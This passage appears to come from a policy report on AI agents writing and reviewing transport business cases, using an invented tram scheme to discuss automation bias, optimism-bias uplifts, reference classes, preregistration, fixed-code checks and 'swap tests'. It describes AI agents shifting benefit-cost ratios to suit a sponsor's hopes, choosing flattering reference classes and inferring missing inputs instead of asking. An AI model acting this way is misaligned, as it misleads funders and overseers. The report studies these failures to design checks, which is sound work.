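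The writer and the reviewer may also miss the same errors. Suppose 20 of 100 appraisals contain a serious error, and an independent reviewer misses 30% of them, so six get through. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the writer and misses 80%, 16 get through. These rates are invented, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which a reviewer running on a different model found errors that one running on the same model missed, and the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence.

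A related worry is that models favour their own writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes about 90% of the measured effect to models' uncertainty about which answer is better. Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of the same things. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text, though the data could not rule out a gap of up to about four percentage points.

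All five models did strongly prefer AI-written text in general, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product description is very different from checking a forecast. Still, if the preference persists, a ministry would not remove it by buying its AI reviewer from a different company, and a council that wrote its own business case in plain prose might be at a disadvantage.

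The choice of reviewer can also decide which papers pass. The judge in the public test was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's agents wrote 17 of the 21 papers that passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It ranked the groups of agents in the same order, so favouritism is not the obvious explanation for OpenAI's share of the passes, but it passed twice as many papers. A ministry that switched reviewers between two funding rounds could change how many tram schemes pass without any change in the schemes.

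### Whether people overrule the AI reviewer

NISTA intends Scout to support its assessors rather than replace them. This works only if they disagree with it when it is wrong. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, gives reason to doubt that they will.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The review notes that the system was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors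 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received flawed ChatGPT suggestions still reasoned significantly worse.

Reviewers may also leave errors in an AI-written appraisal because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work, and correcting a passenger forecast takes a great deal of work.

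Not every experiment has found this. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both people at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public rejected correct AI advice on an identification task more often than they accepted wrong advice. But that experiment did not cover cases in which the AI fails to point out a problem. The more likely danger for the tram is that the assessor accepts the figure of 14 million new trips because Scout did not object to it.

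An assessor could reduce the risk by writing down their own concerns before opening Scout's list, but this would take time, which is already short.

### More pages than anyone can read

Suppose four assessors spend five eight-hour days on a bundle of 150 documents, which gives them about an hour for each document. If the council uses AI to double the bundle, they have half an hour for each. If twice as many councils then apply, the same assessors have a quarter of an hour.

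Sponsors had reasons to pad their submissions before AI, as the Department for Transport's panel found, but paying consultants by the day limited the length. A council that cannot judge its consultants' work will find a longer report from an AI agent no easier to judge. Even reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics often disagreed in the Garden study about whether an analysis was acceptable.

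Validation is also a problem in science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders. Researchers can sometimes test an idea with an experiment, but a ministry can't check a tram appraisal's forecasts against results until the line opens.

AI review would relieve some of the pressure on reviewers, and without it many documents would probably go unread. It suits narrow jobs best, such as checking every number against a file or every reference against a search result. Reviewers could then spend their time on the few assumptions that determine the benefit-cost ratio.

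### Outside review in Britain and Norway

In Britain, NISTA arranges independent reviews, mainly of central government's most complex and risky projects, and the Treasury often requires one before it approves the money. The reviewers support and constructively challenge the official in charge. They work largely from what the project team gives them, so they could miss over-optimism in a well-written appraisal. A council's tram project might not qualify for a review.

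Norway goes further. Since 2000 its finance ministry has required outside consultants who had no part in planning a project to make their own estimate of its cost before parliament votes on the budget. In 2005 the ministry added an earlier review of the choice between solutions, when a tunnel, a bridge and a ferry may all still be possible. Parliament usually sets the budget at about the level that has an 85% chance of being enough.

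If the estimates were perfectly calibrated, 85% of projects would finish within budget. Norwegian researchers found that about four in five early projects did. In Flyvbjerg's 2002 study, 86% of projects exceeded their estimates. The comparison overstates Norway's advantage because its budgets include a generous reserve, but it is consistent with research Eliasson cites, which found that Norwegian overruns fell sharply after the reviews began.

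The results are limited to cost, and there is much less evidence that outside reviewers improve forecasts of traffic or benefits. Norwegian road estimates also tended to rise a good deal during early planning, before the final check, as they did in Sweden.

The Norwegian system is useful because its reviewers make their own estimate instead of only reading the sponsor's. AI could make this affordable for much smaller schemes, including a council's tram. The ministry would need to commission the second appraisal itself and withhold the council's figures from the agent, preferably using a different model. Two agents that share a model and a source could both wrongly estimate 14 million trips.

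### Who answers for a wrong forecast

Forecasters have occasionally had to pay for inaccurate forecasts. The Clem7 toll tunnel in Brisbane opened in 2010 with far less traffic than its investors had expected, and the company that ran it collapsed within a year. Investors and creditors sued the engineering firm AECOM, whose forecast had helped to raise the tunnel's funding, and AECOM settled for more than A$200m. Investors in Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel also sued its forecasters. That case was settled too, so neither produced a ruling on how careful a traffic forecaster has to be.

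These lawsuits were possible because private investors had bought shares or made loans on the strength of the forecast and could measure their losses. Nobody is in that position if a publicly funded tram runs half empty. The taxpayers who paid for it have no contract with the forecaster, and the council that hired the forecaster probably wanted the optimistic figure. Deloitte lost about a fifth of its fee and got a good deal of bad publicity, which is closer to what a consultancy could expect on a public contract.

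An AI agent cannot pay damages or lose a professional reputation, so responsibility has to fall on somebody who used or sold it. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks and advises departments to put an identifiable AI governance officer in charge of managing them. It also allows departments to shift some or all of the liability to whichever third party is best placed to manage the risk.

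For the tram, that third party might be a consultancy. A firm that puts its name on an appraisal written by an agent should be as liable for the forecast as if its own staff had produced it. It would then have a commercial reason to check the agent's work, which may be the most practical protection available. The model's developer is a less likely candidate, because its terms of service will usually disclaim responsibility for how customers use the output.

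Many councils will be tempted to save the consultant's fee by running the agent themselves. If they do, and a new tram line carries fewer passengers than forecast, there is no outside firm to sue or ask for a refund. The official who signed the business case is left to explain the shortfall, but may have moved to another job long before the tram opens.

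## Correcting forecasts with the record of past projects

Analysts can use the cost overrun on one tram line to correct the forecast for the next. In reference class forecasting, they collect the forecast errors of similar completed projects (the reference class) and adjust the new forecast accordingly. They don't need to know whether optimism, misrepresentation or selection caused the errors, only that the errors recur.

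### Reading an uplift from ten tram lines

Suppose the council's analysts find ten completed tram lines that resemble theirs. For each one, they compare the final cost with the estimate at the same stage of planning, leaving out inflation and any allowance for risk. One line came in 5% under its estimate and one was exactly on it. The other eight overran by 10%, 20%, 28%, 32%, 45%, 60%, 90% and 140%. (These figures are invented, and a real class would be larger.)

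Whoever is paying should then decide how much risk of an overrun to accept. Five of the ten lines overran by more than 30%, so if the council adds 30% to its estimate of £1,000m, there is an even chance, going by this record, that the tram will still cost more. Only two lines overran by more than 60%, so adding 60% lowers that chance to one in five. Analysts call the added percentage an uplift.

| Uplift | Chance that the tram still costs more | Cost | BCR |
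|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 in 10 | £1,000m | 1.50 |
| 30% | 5 in 10 | £1,300m | 1.15 |
| 60% | 2 in 10 | £1,600m | 0.94 |

The same ten lines therefore make the tram either low or poor value for money, depending on how much risk the funder will accept.

The even-chance uplift of 30% is too low for an appraisal, because a few very large overruns raise the average overrun on the ten lines to 42%. If a ministry funded ten such trams and added 30% to each, it would set aside £13,000m and spend £14,200m. Adding 42% would provide just enough. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) recommended the average for this reason in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, their review of the evidence behind the British uplifts. With the average uplift, the tram's BCR is 1.06.

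### The British uplifts

For most schemes, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) spares the council the work of building a class. Analysts decide what type of project they have and which stage it has reached, look up the uplift, add it to the basic cost estimate, and then test other values. These are the uplifts in the May 2024 edition, which the Department for Transport has since replaced:

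| Type of project | Strategic outline business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, including trams | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and other buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| *The tram's BCR with the rail uplift* | *0.96* | *1.13* | *1.15* |

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects (2020), calculates the uplifts as average overruns. The consultancy's database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, so it does not independently confirm his results. For rail at the full business case, the database had 355 projects from around the world.

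The median rail overrun was 19% at all three planning stages, although the consultants had expected the whole distribution of overruns to shrink as planning advanced. Only the larger overruns shrank, and the level that one project in five exceeded fell from 121% at the first stage to 77% at the second and 60% at the third. One of the consultants' explanations is that planners anchor on their early figures. De Reyck and colleagues were not fully convinced, because their own data on British rail projects suggested that the median should fall.

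Their averages also leave out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. The reviewers objected that disasters are part of the risk. This trimming may help explain why the rail uplift is 30%, while Flyvbjerg's group has published averages of around 40%.

Analysts can also calculate an allowance by listing the project's own risks, such as an unmapped sewer, and estimating the probability and cost of each. The Department for Transport advises them to calculate both this allowance and the one based on past projects, and to report one of them. Past projects are usually the better guide early on, and the list of risks becomes more useful as the design settles. If the two figures are far apart, the council may have misunderstood its risks.

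The required uplifts apply only to construction and other investment costs. The Department for Transport tells analysts to examine optimism about passenger numbers through sensitivity tests, so the headline ratio can still use the sponsor's forecast uncorrected. But Oxford Global Projects found that passenger numbers on 132 railways were 25% below forecast on average. If the tram lost a quarter of its 34 million trips, and all the lost trips were new ones, its benefits would fall by about 16%. The 30% cost uplift alone puts the tram in the low band, but with this loss of benefits as well, its BCR would be 0.97, just inside the poor band.

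HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias calls for adjustments based on past or similar projects and on what is unusual about the new one. It reserves these ready-made percentage uplifts for cases where better data are lacking. The Transport and Infrastructure Council's *Australian Transport Assessment and Planning Guidelines* give uplifts a smaller role, with analysts using them in a sensitivity test if they find evidence of optimism.

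### Whether the corrections improve accuracy

Most of the direct evidence comes from outside transport. Oxford Global Projects reviewed studies in which reference class forecasting gave better cost estimates than conventional methods for 420 building projects in Turkey, especially at early stages, and for the Bujagali hydropower dam. Two studies of British offshore wind farms, with nine and ten projects, found that the method made finishing on time and on budget more likely. Although the consultancy's business is building reference classes, it concluded that the method beats the alternatives only when the past projects are similar, the projects are reasonably large, and the class contains enough projects.

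Britain's Department for Transport reported in a covering note on rail research that, with uplifts and contingencies included, estimates had risen by only 7% on average between planning stages. This is encouraging, but the research covered Network Rail's own projects, which are mostly small. The median cost of the 5,294 that Oxford Global Projects examined was £650,000, and the invented tram costs about 1,500 times as much.

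*Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition* (Ellis, 2026), a thesis on American defence spending, cites research by Park reporting that British overruns fell from 38% to 5% after the government required the method for major projects. Suppose a project costs £1,380m. Its overrun is 38% against an estimate of £1,000m, but only 5% if that estimate is raised by 31%. The forecast is much better, which is what an appraisal needs, but the project costs the same, so the fall in overruns is not evidence of a saving.

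De Reyck and colleagues asked for a statistical comparison of the method's predictions with actual costs since Britain first adopted it in 2004, which would settle the question for transport. They also wanted the consultants to fit the uplifts on some projects and check them on others. They could not run either test themselves because the project data were confidential. They still judged the method the most suitable one for early-stage estimates. Uncorrected rail forecasts have been so poor that even a rough correction is very likely to improve them.

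### Is every project different?

The Department for Transport's advisory panel doubted the value of uniform adjustments and wanted each project's adjustment to reflect its geology, permissions and likely causes of delay. The standard uplift is the same for a tram line through waterlogged ground as for one along a disused railway, even though the first is riskier.

Defenders of the method reply that considering a project's details lets optimism into the forecast. Any council can list reasons why its tram will avoid the usual problems, and the sponsors of the lines that overran could have written similar lists. Oxford Global Projects also looked for differences that would justify splitting its classes of projects. Cost overruns did not differ significantly by world region or budget. They rose with planned duration, from about 13% for three-year projects to 30% for ten-year ones, but that trend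 was no longer significant once the consultants allowed for project type.

The consultants' failure to find differences in their data doesn't show that all trams carry the same risk. De Reyck and colleagues pointed out that some categories were small enough to hide real differences, that the main test compared medians although the uplifts are averages, and that the consultants had mostly examined one factor at a time.

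The disagreement matters less when a minister is choosing between two trams, because a uniform uplift leaves them in the same order. The uplift does help the minister decide whether either tram is worth building, or whether a road would be a better use of the money.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected to this kind of comparison. It told the government's infrastructure advisers that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). With the current uplifts, a tram and a road that both start with a BCR of 1.5 end up at 1.15 and 1.25. Railways have overrun more than roads in all of the large datasets, so a larger uplift for rail does not in itself distort the comparison.

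A subtler problem is that the record covers only completed projects, which had won funding. If selection caused much of their overrun, an uplift based on them is about right for the project that wins funding but too large for the other candidates, whose forecasts were closer to the truth.

### Sponsors who expect the correction

A sponsor that knows the uplift can lower its estimate in advance to offset it. If the council wants a BCR of 1.5 after a 30% uplift, it can trim its cost estimate to £769m, because £769m plus 30% is £1,000m. If the tram then costs £1,300m, it enters the record with an overrun of 69%, instead of the 30% it would have had against an estimate of £1,000m. Enough cases like this would push up the uplift in the next edition, giving the next council a reason to trim further.

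How often this happens is unknown. The Department for Transport makes the final decision on the uplift, but that does not help when the basic estimate itself has been trimmed. Somebody has to check the price of track and the number of stops, or make a separate estimate, as Norway's outside consultants do.

A related fear is that project managers will spend any allowance they are given. British rules reduce this risk by keeping the uplift in the economic case and basing the working budget's contingency on the list of project risks.

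### Projects with no predecessors

Nobody has built a commercial fusion power station, so there is no record of how the costs of such stations compare with their estimates. Planners of STEP, a British fusion programme, have instead used the records of projects in nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and big transport projects, according to *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026). Woodruff and colleagues question whether risks carry over from one field to another, but see no other practical way to correct early estimates with evidence.

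They also found that even where past projects exist, public data often include only the estimate at the final investment decision and the final cost, while earlier estimates and detailed lists of risks stay confidential.

Transport has milder versions of the same problem. A city might propose a "trackless tram", a long vehicle on rubber tyres that follows markings on the road. Flyvbjerg (2004) put guided buses with wheels on the road in the road class and guided buses on tracks in the rail class. His uplifts for an even chance of overrun were 15% for roads and 40% for rail. If the trackless tram had the same costs and benefits as the council's tram, its BCR would be 1.30 with the road uplift and 1.07 with the rail uplift. Under the current guidance, analysts can apply a higher uplift to particularly novel schemes and may need to build their own reference class for an unusual project. The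 sponsor usually has little reason to choose the higher uplift.

### What AI could add

Building a reference class by hand is slow. Someone has to find the estimate in an old business case and the final cost in an audit, then check whether both figures use the same prices and cover the same project. In a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Ellis gives this as a main reason why the US defence department has not widely adopted the method. Ellis proposes a system in which AI extracts the figures from unstructured documents, selects comparable programmes, and produces a range of likely costs with probabilities.

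An AI agent could do the same with transport business cases, audits and evaluations. With data on thousands of projects instead of hundreds, analysts could separate trams in narrow old streets from trams on former railway land. This would largely address the panel's complaint about uniform adjustments. The panel also wants the government to use AI to build up its evidence.

De Reyck and colleagues think machine learning that predicts overruns for individual activities in a construction plan could beat reference class forecasting. The machine learning approach needs a detailed plan, though, which a council rarely has when it first decides it wants a tram.

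There is little evidence that AI-built reference classes improve forecasts. Ellis describes the thesis as qualitative and bases its findings on earlier literature and simulated analysis, though it also includes a back-test on official programme reports held out for the purpose. It covers weapons programmes, which are very different from tram lines, and there seems to be no published test that compares AI-built and hand-built reference classes on transport projects. Ellis makes a reasonable case for trying the method, but the thesis is not evidence that a council's forecast would improve.

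Extraction errors can also be easy to miss. Oxford Global Projects' report has two tables of average overruns in running costs. One gives 70% for roads and 1% for railways, and the other gives 23% for roads and 70% for railways. The first is almost certainly right, because 23 roads at 70% and 49 railways at 1% average about 23%, the figure it gives for all projects together. An agent that read only the second table would report a large overrun for railways and cite a real page for it. Arithmetic would catch this error, but if a similar one occurred in a single project's audit, there would be nothing to check it against.

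### Choosing a flattering class

With this method, the people who want the project no longer make the forecast, but somebody still has to choose the class of past projects. If an AI agent chooses it for the council, the agent could also search for a class that gives a favourable benefit-cost ratio.

Oxford Global Projects published two reference classes that could plausibly apply to a British tram. One contains 355 rail projects from around the world, and the other contains only the 18 British ones. For the full business case, the table gives the cost uplift from each class and the tram's BCR after that uplift.

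| Class | Average overrun | Median overrun | Overrun that one in five exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 rail projects worldwide | 30% (BCR 1.15) | 19% (BCR 1.26) | 60% (BCR 0.94) |
| 18 British rail projects | 39% (BCR 1.08) | 12% (BCR 1.34) | 68% (BCR 0.89) |

An agent aiming for a high ratio would choose the British median. It could easily justify using British projects, because British rules and contractors are the closest match for a British tram, and using the median, because it describes a typical project. Another agent could defend the British average just as easily and report 1.08.

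Someone who knows the subject would reject the 12%, because the consultants consider a class of fewer than 20 projects too small and the British uplifts are averages. A council's own officials may not know either fact. They would see a calculation that uses real data and the method the government recommends.

Mixing classes is harder to spot. The average shortfall in passengers was 25% worldwide but only 10% on the 14 British railways with data. An agent gets a BCR of 0.97 if it uses the worldwide class for both costs and passengers, 1.01 if it uses the British class for both, and 1.08 if it takes costs from the worldwide class and passengers from the British one. The difference is small, but it moves the tram clearly above break-even.

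Finer classes would make it more tempting to choose one with a low average overrun. Suppose an agent divides the record into ten classes of 20 projects each, and all ten have the same true average overrun of 30%. If individual overruns have a standard deviation of 39%, as in Flyvbjerg's 2002 sample, the average of 20 projects has a standard error of 39 ÷ √20, or about 8.7 percentage points. The lowest of the ten averages would typically be about 17% by chance. An agent that chose that class would raise the tram's BCR from 1.15 to about 1.29, and could easily find a reason to call those 20 projects the most similar.

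Oxford Global Projects describes 20 to 30 similar projects as enough for meaningful insights. De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for that, and the calculation supports them. Estimates can still change as a class grows beyond that size. The even-chance uplift for rail was 40% in 2004, when the class had 46 projects, and 19% in 2020, when it had 355.

The official rules also leave room to argue for a lower uplift. The Department for Transport says it does not generally expect an uplift below the one for the next stage unless the sponsor has evidence to justify it. For a road at the first stage, that minimum would be 23%, but the example in the guidance gives 46%, the uplift for the first stage itself. If the council's agent follows the rule and ignores the example, it can argue for 33% instead of 56% on the tram's strategic outline case, which would raise the BCR from 0.96 to 1.13.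 The simplest protection is for the ministry to name the class and the uplift before the council's agent starts work.

### Keeping the record

An AI agent can only extract project results that someone has recorded. The consultancy's data for Britain cover only 18 rail projects for costs and 14 for passengers, compared with 202 and 219 for roads. Its worldwide rail cost data stop in 2011. A correction based on these older railways is too large if planners have since become better at estimating, and too small if construction has become more complicated.

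The record of past projects is improving slowly. The Department for Transport has published more than 80 evaluation reports since 2013, according to its *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026). It now wants analysts to plan the evaluation while they write the appraisal, by identifying the assumptions that a later study should test. It also wants them to store their analysis so that evaluators can use it after the project opens. Where appropriate, evaluators will calculate a new benefit-cost ratio from the actual results. The department also plans more evaluations of older projects.

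It has also promised a study comparing estimated and actual costs for a range of completed transport projects. The study will cover the uplifts and how sponsors estimate basic costs and risks. It is close to what De Reyck and colleagues asked for in 2021, and it could finally show whether the corrected British estimates were more accurate than the uncorrected ones. It won't cover passenger forecasts, where the rail errors have been at least as serious.

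The results would be most useful if the ministry published, for each project, the estimate at each stage, the year of its prices, any contingency it included, and the final cost. At present, sponsors can use the Department for Transport's *TAG* optimism bias workbook, which contains the finished curves for each class. A council can read any uplift from these curves, but an outsider cannot see which railways are in the class or regroup them. If the council's agent built its own class from other documents, a reviewer would need the same figures for every project in it.

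The reviewer would also need to know what changed during the project, such as the addition of a hospital extension. De Reyck and colleagues suggest that projects with significant changes should go back to the first business-case stage for a new estimate and a new approval. The cost of the extension would then be recorded as the result of a decision rather than as a forecasting error.

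## Tests for the automated analysis itself

Uplifts correct for planners' average past errors, but they don't help a reviewer judge whether the council's covering note influenced an AI-written appraisal, or whether the appraisal was the best of 100 runs. Other checks can help, because an AI agent can repeat a job cheaply and its software can record every step. A ministry could fix the analysis plan in advance, have ordinary code do the calculations, and demand the analysis log. It could also rerun the whole appraisal, test whether the result changes when only the sponsor's stated preference is changed, and try the agent on projects whose results are already known.

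Researchers have tried versions of most of these six checks on other kinds of analysis. Nobody seems to have published a trial of any of them on an infrastructure appraisal, so applying them to the tram is inference. The nearest precedent is the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which compared an AI tool with human researchers at sorting the public's written answers to consultations.

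### A plan fixed before the results

Medical researchers often preregister a trial, which means they publish their analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't change the plan to suit the results. This doesn't work as it stands for AI analysis, because anyone can run the model before registering a plan. A council could keep running an agent until it gets a benefit-cost ratio of 1.9 and then register the instructions that produced it.

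Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering an analysis for a model that no company has released yet. Researchers finalize their procedure using current models, register it with rules for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released.

Researchers tested whether the choice of prompts and settings could make a model report a false effect. They used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether an AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the later day was lower only half of the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model called at least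 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

Of the 23 manipulations that had worked in the review task, 17 failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task. The researchers then followed their own advice and registered a plan on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. When they ran it on that model, six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed.

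Most of the successful diary manipulations were probably lucky draws. A model that picked days at random would have about a 31% chance of choosing the later one at least 53 times in 100. About 24% of all valid diary results reached that threshold, and after a successful manipulation the next model reached it 27% of the time, which is hardly more often. Preregistration removed the lucky draws, so it is useful against a council that reruns an agent until it gets lucky, but it doesn't help against a bias that the council writes into the plan. If the plan sets the tram's time saving at 11 minutes, every future model will calculate a BCR of 1.64.

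The tram's plan should fix the method the agent will use to estimate the time saving, including which traffic counts and growth forecast it will use, rather than the saving itself. It should also state the exact brief, the options to compare, the study area, the formula for the headline ratio, and what the agent must do if an input is missing. The council needs to file the plan before running its own traffic model, because anyone who already knows the inputs can work out the ratio on a spreadsheet.

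Waiting for the next qualifying model adds little delay. Over the ten months that Thomas and colleagues studied, the median wait was about ten days, much less time than an appraisal takes to prepare. Waiting is useless without the registration, though, because four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues registered still gave a false result with at least one combination.

The obvious way to cheat is to file several analysis plans and disclose only the one that gave the desired result. To prevent this, some public registries block near-duplicates or force publication after a set period. A ministry could do better by keeping its own register and accepting only one plan for each scheme.

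### Code that calculates and decides

An AI agent can make errors when it builds its own spreadsheet. The leading agent in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) scored 76.67% in October at building financial models. Ordinary software that analysts have tested can calculate a benefit-cost ratio without such errors and can also control what the agent may report.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built a system of this kind for brain scans. An AI agent turns a research question into a plan in a fixed format, which states the effect to test, the data, the adjustments and the pass marks. Software locks the plan before anyone calculates a result. Fixed code then runs the analysis and applies five tests:

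1. Does the result survive a correction for every analysis that the agent tried?
2. Could a measured nuisance, such as a difference between scanners, explain it?
3. Is the sample large enough?
4. Do at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree?
5. Does the effect appear again in separate data?

The AI model writes the summary, and software discards any number in it that differs from the calculation.

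The researchers tested each method on 150 claims in which they had planted a flaw. They also tested it on claims that the published literature supports or fails to support. The table gives the share of claims that each method accepted.

| Method | Planted flaws (150) | Unsupported by the literature (15) | Supported by the literature (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule from an earlier system | 38% | 40% | 65% |
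| One AI judge | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Any statistically significant result | 28% | 13% | 52% |
| Panel of three AI reviewers | 23% | 13% | 48% |
| CONFIRM, lightest standard | 3% | 40% | 61% |
| CONFIRM, strictest standard | 0% | 13% | 48% |

The gap on planted flaws is very large, but each flaw broke a rule that the code was designed to enforce. CONFIRM had no such lead on 15 real claims that the literature doesn't support. Its strictest standard accepted 13% of them, the same as the two best alternatives, and its least strict accepted 40%, the same as the worst, although 15 claims are too few to say much. The strictest standard also rejected 59% of a wider set of 51 claims that the literature supports. Most of the rejected claims did not replicate in separate data, so the rejections may partly reflect errors in the literature.

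Many of the planted flaws were comparisons between patients scanned mostly at one site and healthy people scanned mostly at another, so a difference between scanners looked like a disease. The most useful finding for appraisals is that the AI reviewers accepted most of these claims even though they had the evidence of the problem, while a fixed rule caught every one.

A benefit-cost ratio doesn't come with a significance test, so a ministry would have to write its own rules. Some are easy to write, such as requiring the correct discount rate, a 60-year period, and a test with no growth after the last modelled year. The 60% rule also carries over. Suppose fifty neutral AI appraisals of the tram produce ratios that average 1.45, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, about 41% are above 1.5 and 57% are between 1 and 1.5. Neither "medium" nor "low" reaches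 60%, so the code would rightly report the scheme as borderline.

Fixed code can also hide a mistake. *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling* (2026) describes AI agents that built all 12 tunnel models they attempted, in about six minutes each, and every model passed an automatic audit. It warns that when an agent leaves out a value, a default in the shared script can fill the gap and produce a model that looks well formed. *CrossTraffic* (2026), which describes a system that turns transport engineering manuals into code for AI agents, reports that in a few cases the strict input forms encouraged AI models to infer a missing value instead of asking for it. If the tram's form demands a bus speed for 2050 and the council hasn't supplied one, the agent may well enter a plausible number. The form needs a box for "not known", and the code should stop when an agent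 ticks it.

The ministry would pay to write the code once and then to update it whenever the guidance changes. Before paying, it could copy the design of an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who gave agents the same model of a city's road network and the same travel demand and varied only the tools. Comparing an agent that has a verified traffic program with one that doesn't would show how much the program adds.

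### The swap test

To run a swap test, the ministry gives an agent the council's brief many times and changes only the stated preference. Any difference in the average ratio comes from the wording, so the test catches sycophancy that nobody could see in a single appraisal. Suppose that the ministry does this for the tram, with fifty runs for each version and the same spread of 0.22 throughout:

| Brief | Average BCR | Runs above 1.5 | Runs at 1.9 or more |
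|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1.30 | 18% | under 1% |
| Neutral | 1.45 | 41% | 2% |
| Hopeful | 1.70 | 82% | 18% |

A hopeful sentence adds 0.25 and moves the typical run from the low band to the medium one. With fifty runs for each brief, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.22 × √(2 ÷ 50), or 0.044, so the shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. About a dozen runs per brief would usually be enough to detect a shift of 0.25. Detecting a shift of 0.10, which is still enough to change the label on many schemes, would take about 76 runs per brief.

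One run might cost from $16, the leading agent's cost for a financial model in Vals AI's benchmark, to about $170, a hundred times the price of a run in the Garden study. At those prices, 150 runs would cost between $2,400 and about $25,000. The ministry could also test each new model once on a few typical schemes instead of on every tram scheme.

The test agent should have as much opportunity to try alternatives as the real one. The agents that Miao and colleagues studied diverged only after their first round of analysis. A swap test that gives the agent one quick attempt could therefore find nothing, even if the council's agent shifts a lot when it has a whole week to work.

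The test also needs harmless changes to the prompt for comparison. The Department for Transport found that its consultation tool was sensitive to small changes in its prompts. If the tram's ratio also moves by 0.2 when the ministry replaces "please appraise" with "please assess", the agent is unstable in general, and its response to the hopeful note is only one example.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. An agent that always assumes 11 minutes would pass because it would give the same high ratio for every brief. The agent can also pick up the sponsor's wishes from other documents, such as a press release among the attachments or a drawing with a slogan on it, so the ministry should check the whole bundle and not only the covering note. A council can run the same test in private to find out which wording produces the highest ratio.

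### Fifty reruns and a submitted ratio of 1.9

The council now submits its own appraisal of the tram, with a BCR of 1.9. A neutral body, perhaps a unit in the ministry, compares it with the fifty neutral runs, only one of which has a BCR of 1.9 or more. Doubling that share, 1/50, gives an m-value of 0.04.

Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of the m-value. If one run in fifty reaches 1.9, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 11%, which puts the m-value between almost zero and 0.21. If ten runs in 500 reached 1.9, the m-value would still be 0.04, but with a standard error of about 0.013. Those 500 runs would cost between $8,000 and $85,000, which is trivial for a £1,000m tram but hard to justify for a bus lane.

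The answer also depends on which runs the body counts. Miao and colleagues pooled neutral agents with agents that held opposite beliefs, to cover more of the analyses that a reasonable person might choose. If the body did the same with the three briefs in the table, about 7% of the pooled runs would reach 1.9, and the m-value would rise to about 0.14. Neutral runs are the better comparison because a sponsor's hopes are not a legitimate reason for appraisals to differ, but the body has to choose which runs to count before it sees the council's figure.

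The reviewer should not give a minister 1.9 as the tram's benefit-cost ratio. The fifty neutral runs average 1.45, which is in the low band, though about 20 of them fall in the medium band. The gap does not prove that the council cheated. An honest agent gets 1.9 about one time in fifty, and the council may have information that the neutral agent lacked, such as plans to close a bus lane.

The sensible next step is to find where the council's choices differ from those in a typical run and ask for the evidence behind each. If the council can show that buses will slow down, the neutral body can add that evidence to its brief and run the agent again. If the average rises to 1.75, the council's 1.9 is no longer unusual. If it stays at 1.45, the evidence doesn't explain the council's figure.

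The neutral average may be much too high, because every run uses the same inputs from the council. Raising the cost by 30% would alone cut the benefit-cost ratio from 1.45 to 1.12.

Using the m-value as a pass mark would also encourage councils to game the test. If the ministry rejected every figure with an m-value below 0.05, councils would soon learn to submit 1.88, the highest ratio that passes. It would be safer to base the value-for-money label on the neutral average and treat the council's figure as a claim that needs evidence.

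Asking the model how sure it is would take less computing than fifty reruns, but may not reveal its errors. When developers at the Department for Transport checked the probabilities that a model assigned to its own answers, these were close to 100% every time, even when human reviewers thought the model was wrong.

Someone would have to set up the neutral body. *Designing a national benefit–cost analysis system* (Whittington, 2025) suggests that a well-designed national system that uses generative AI may overcome some of the optimism and misrepresentation in one-off appraisals. Although this is a proposal rather than a finding, a standing body would at least spread the cost of the prompts, code and expertise over many schemes.

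### The log, including the discarded runs

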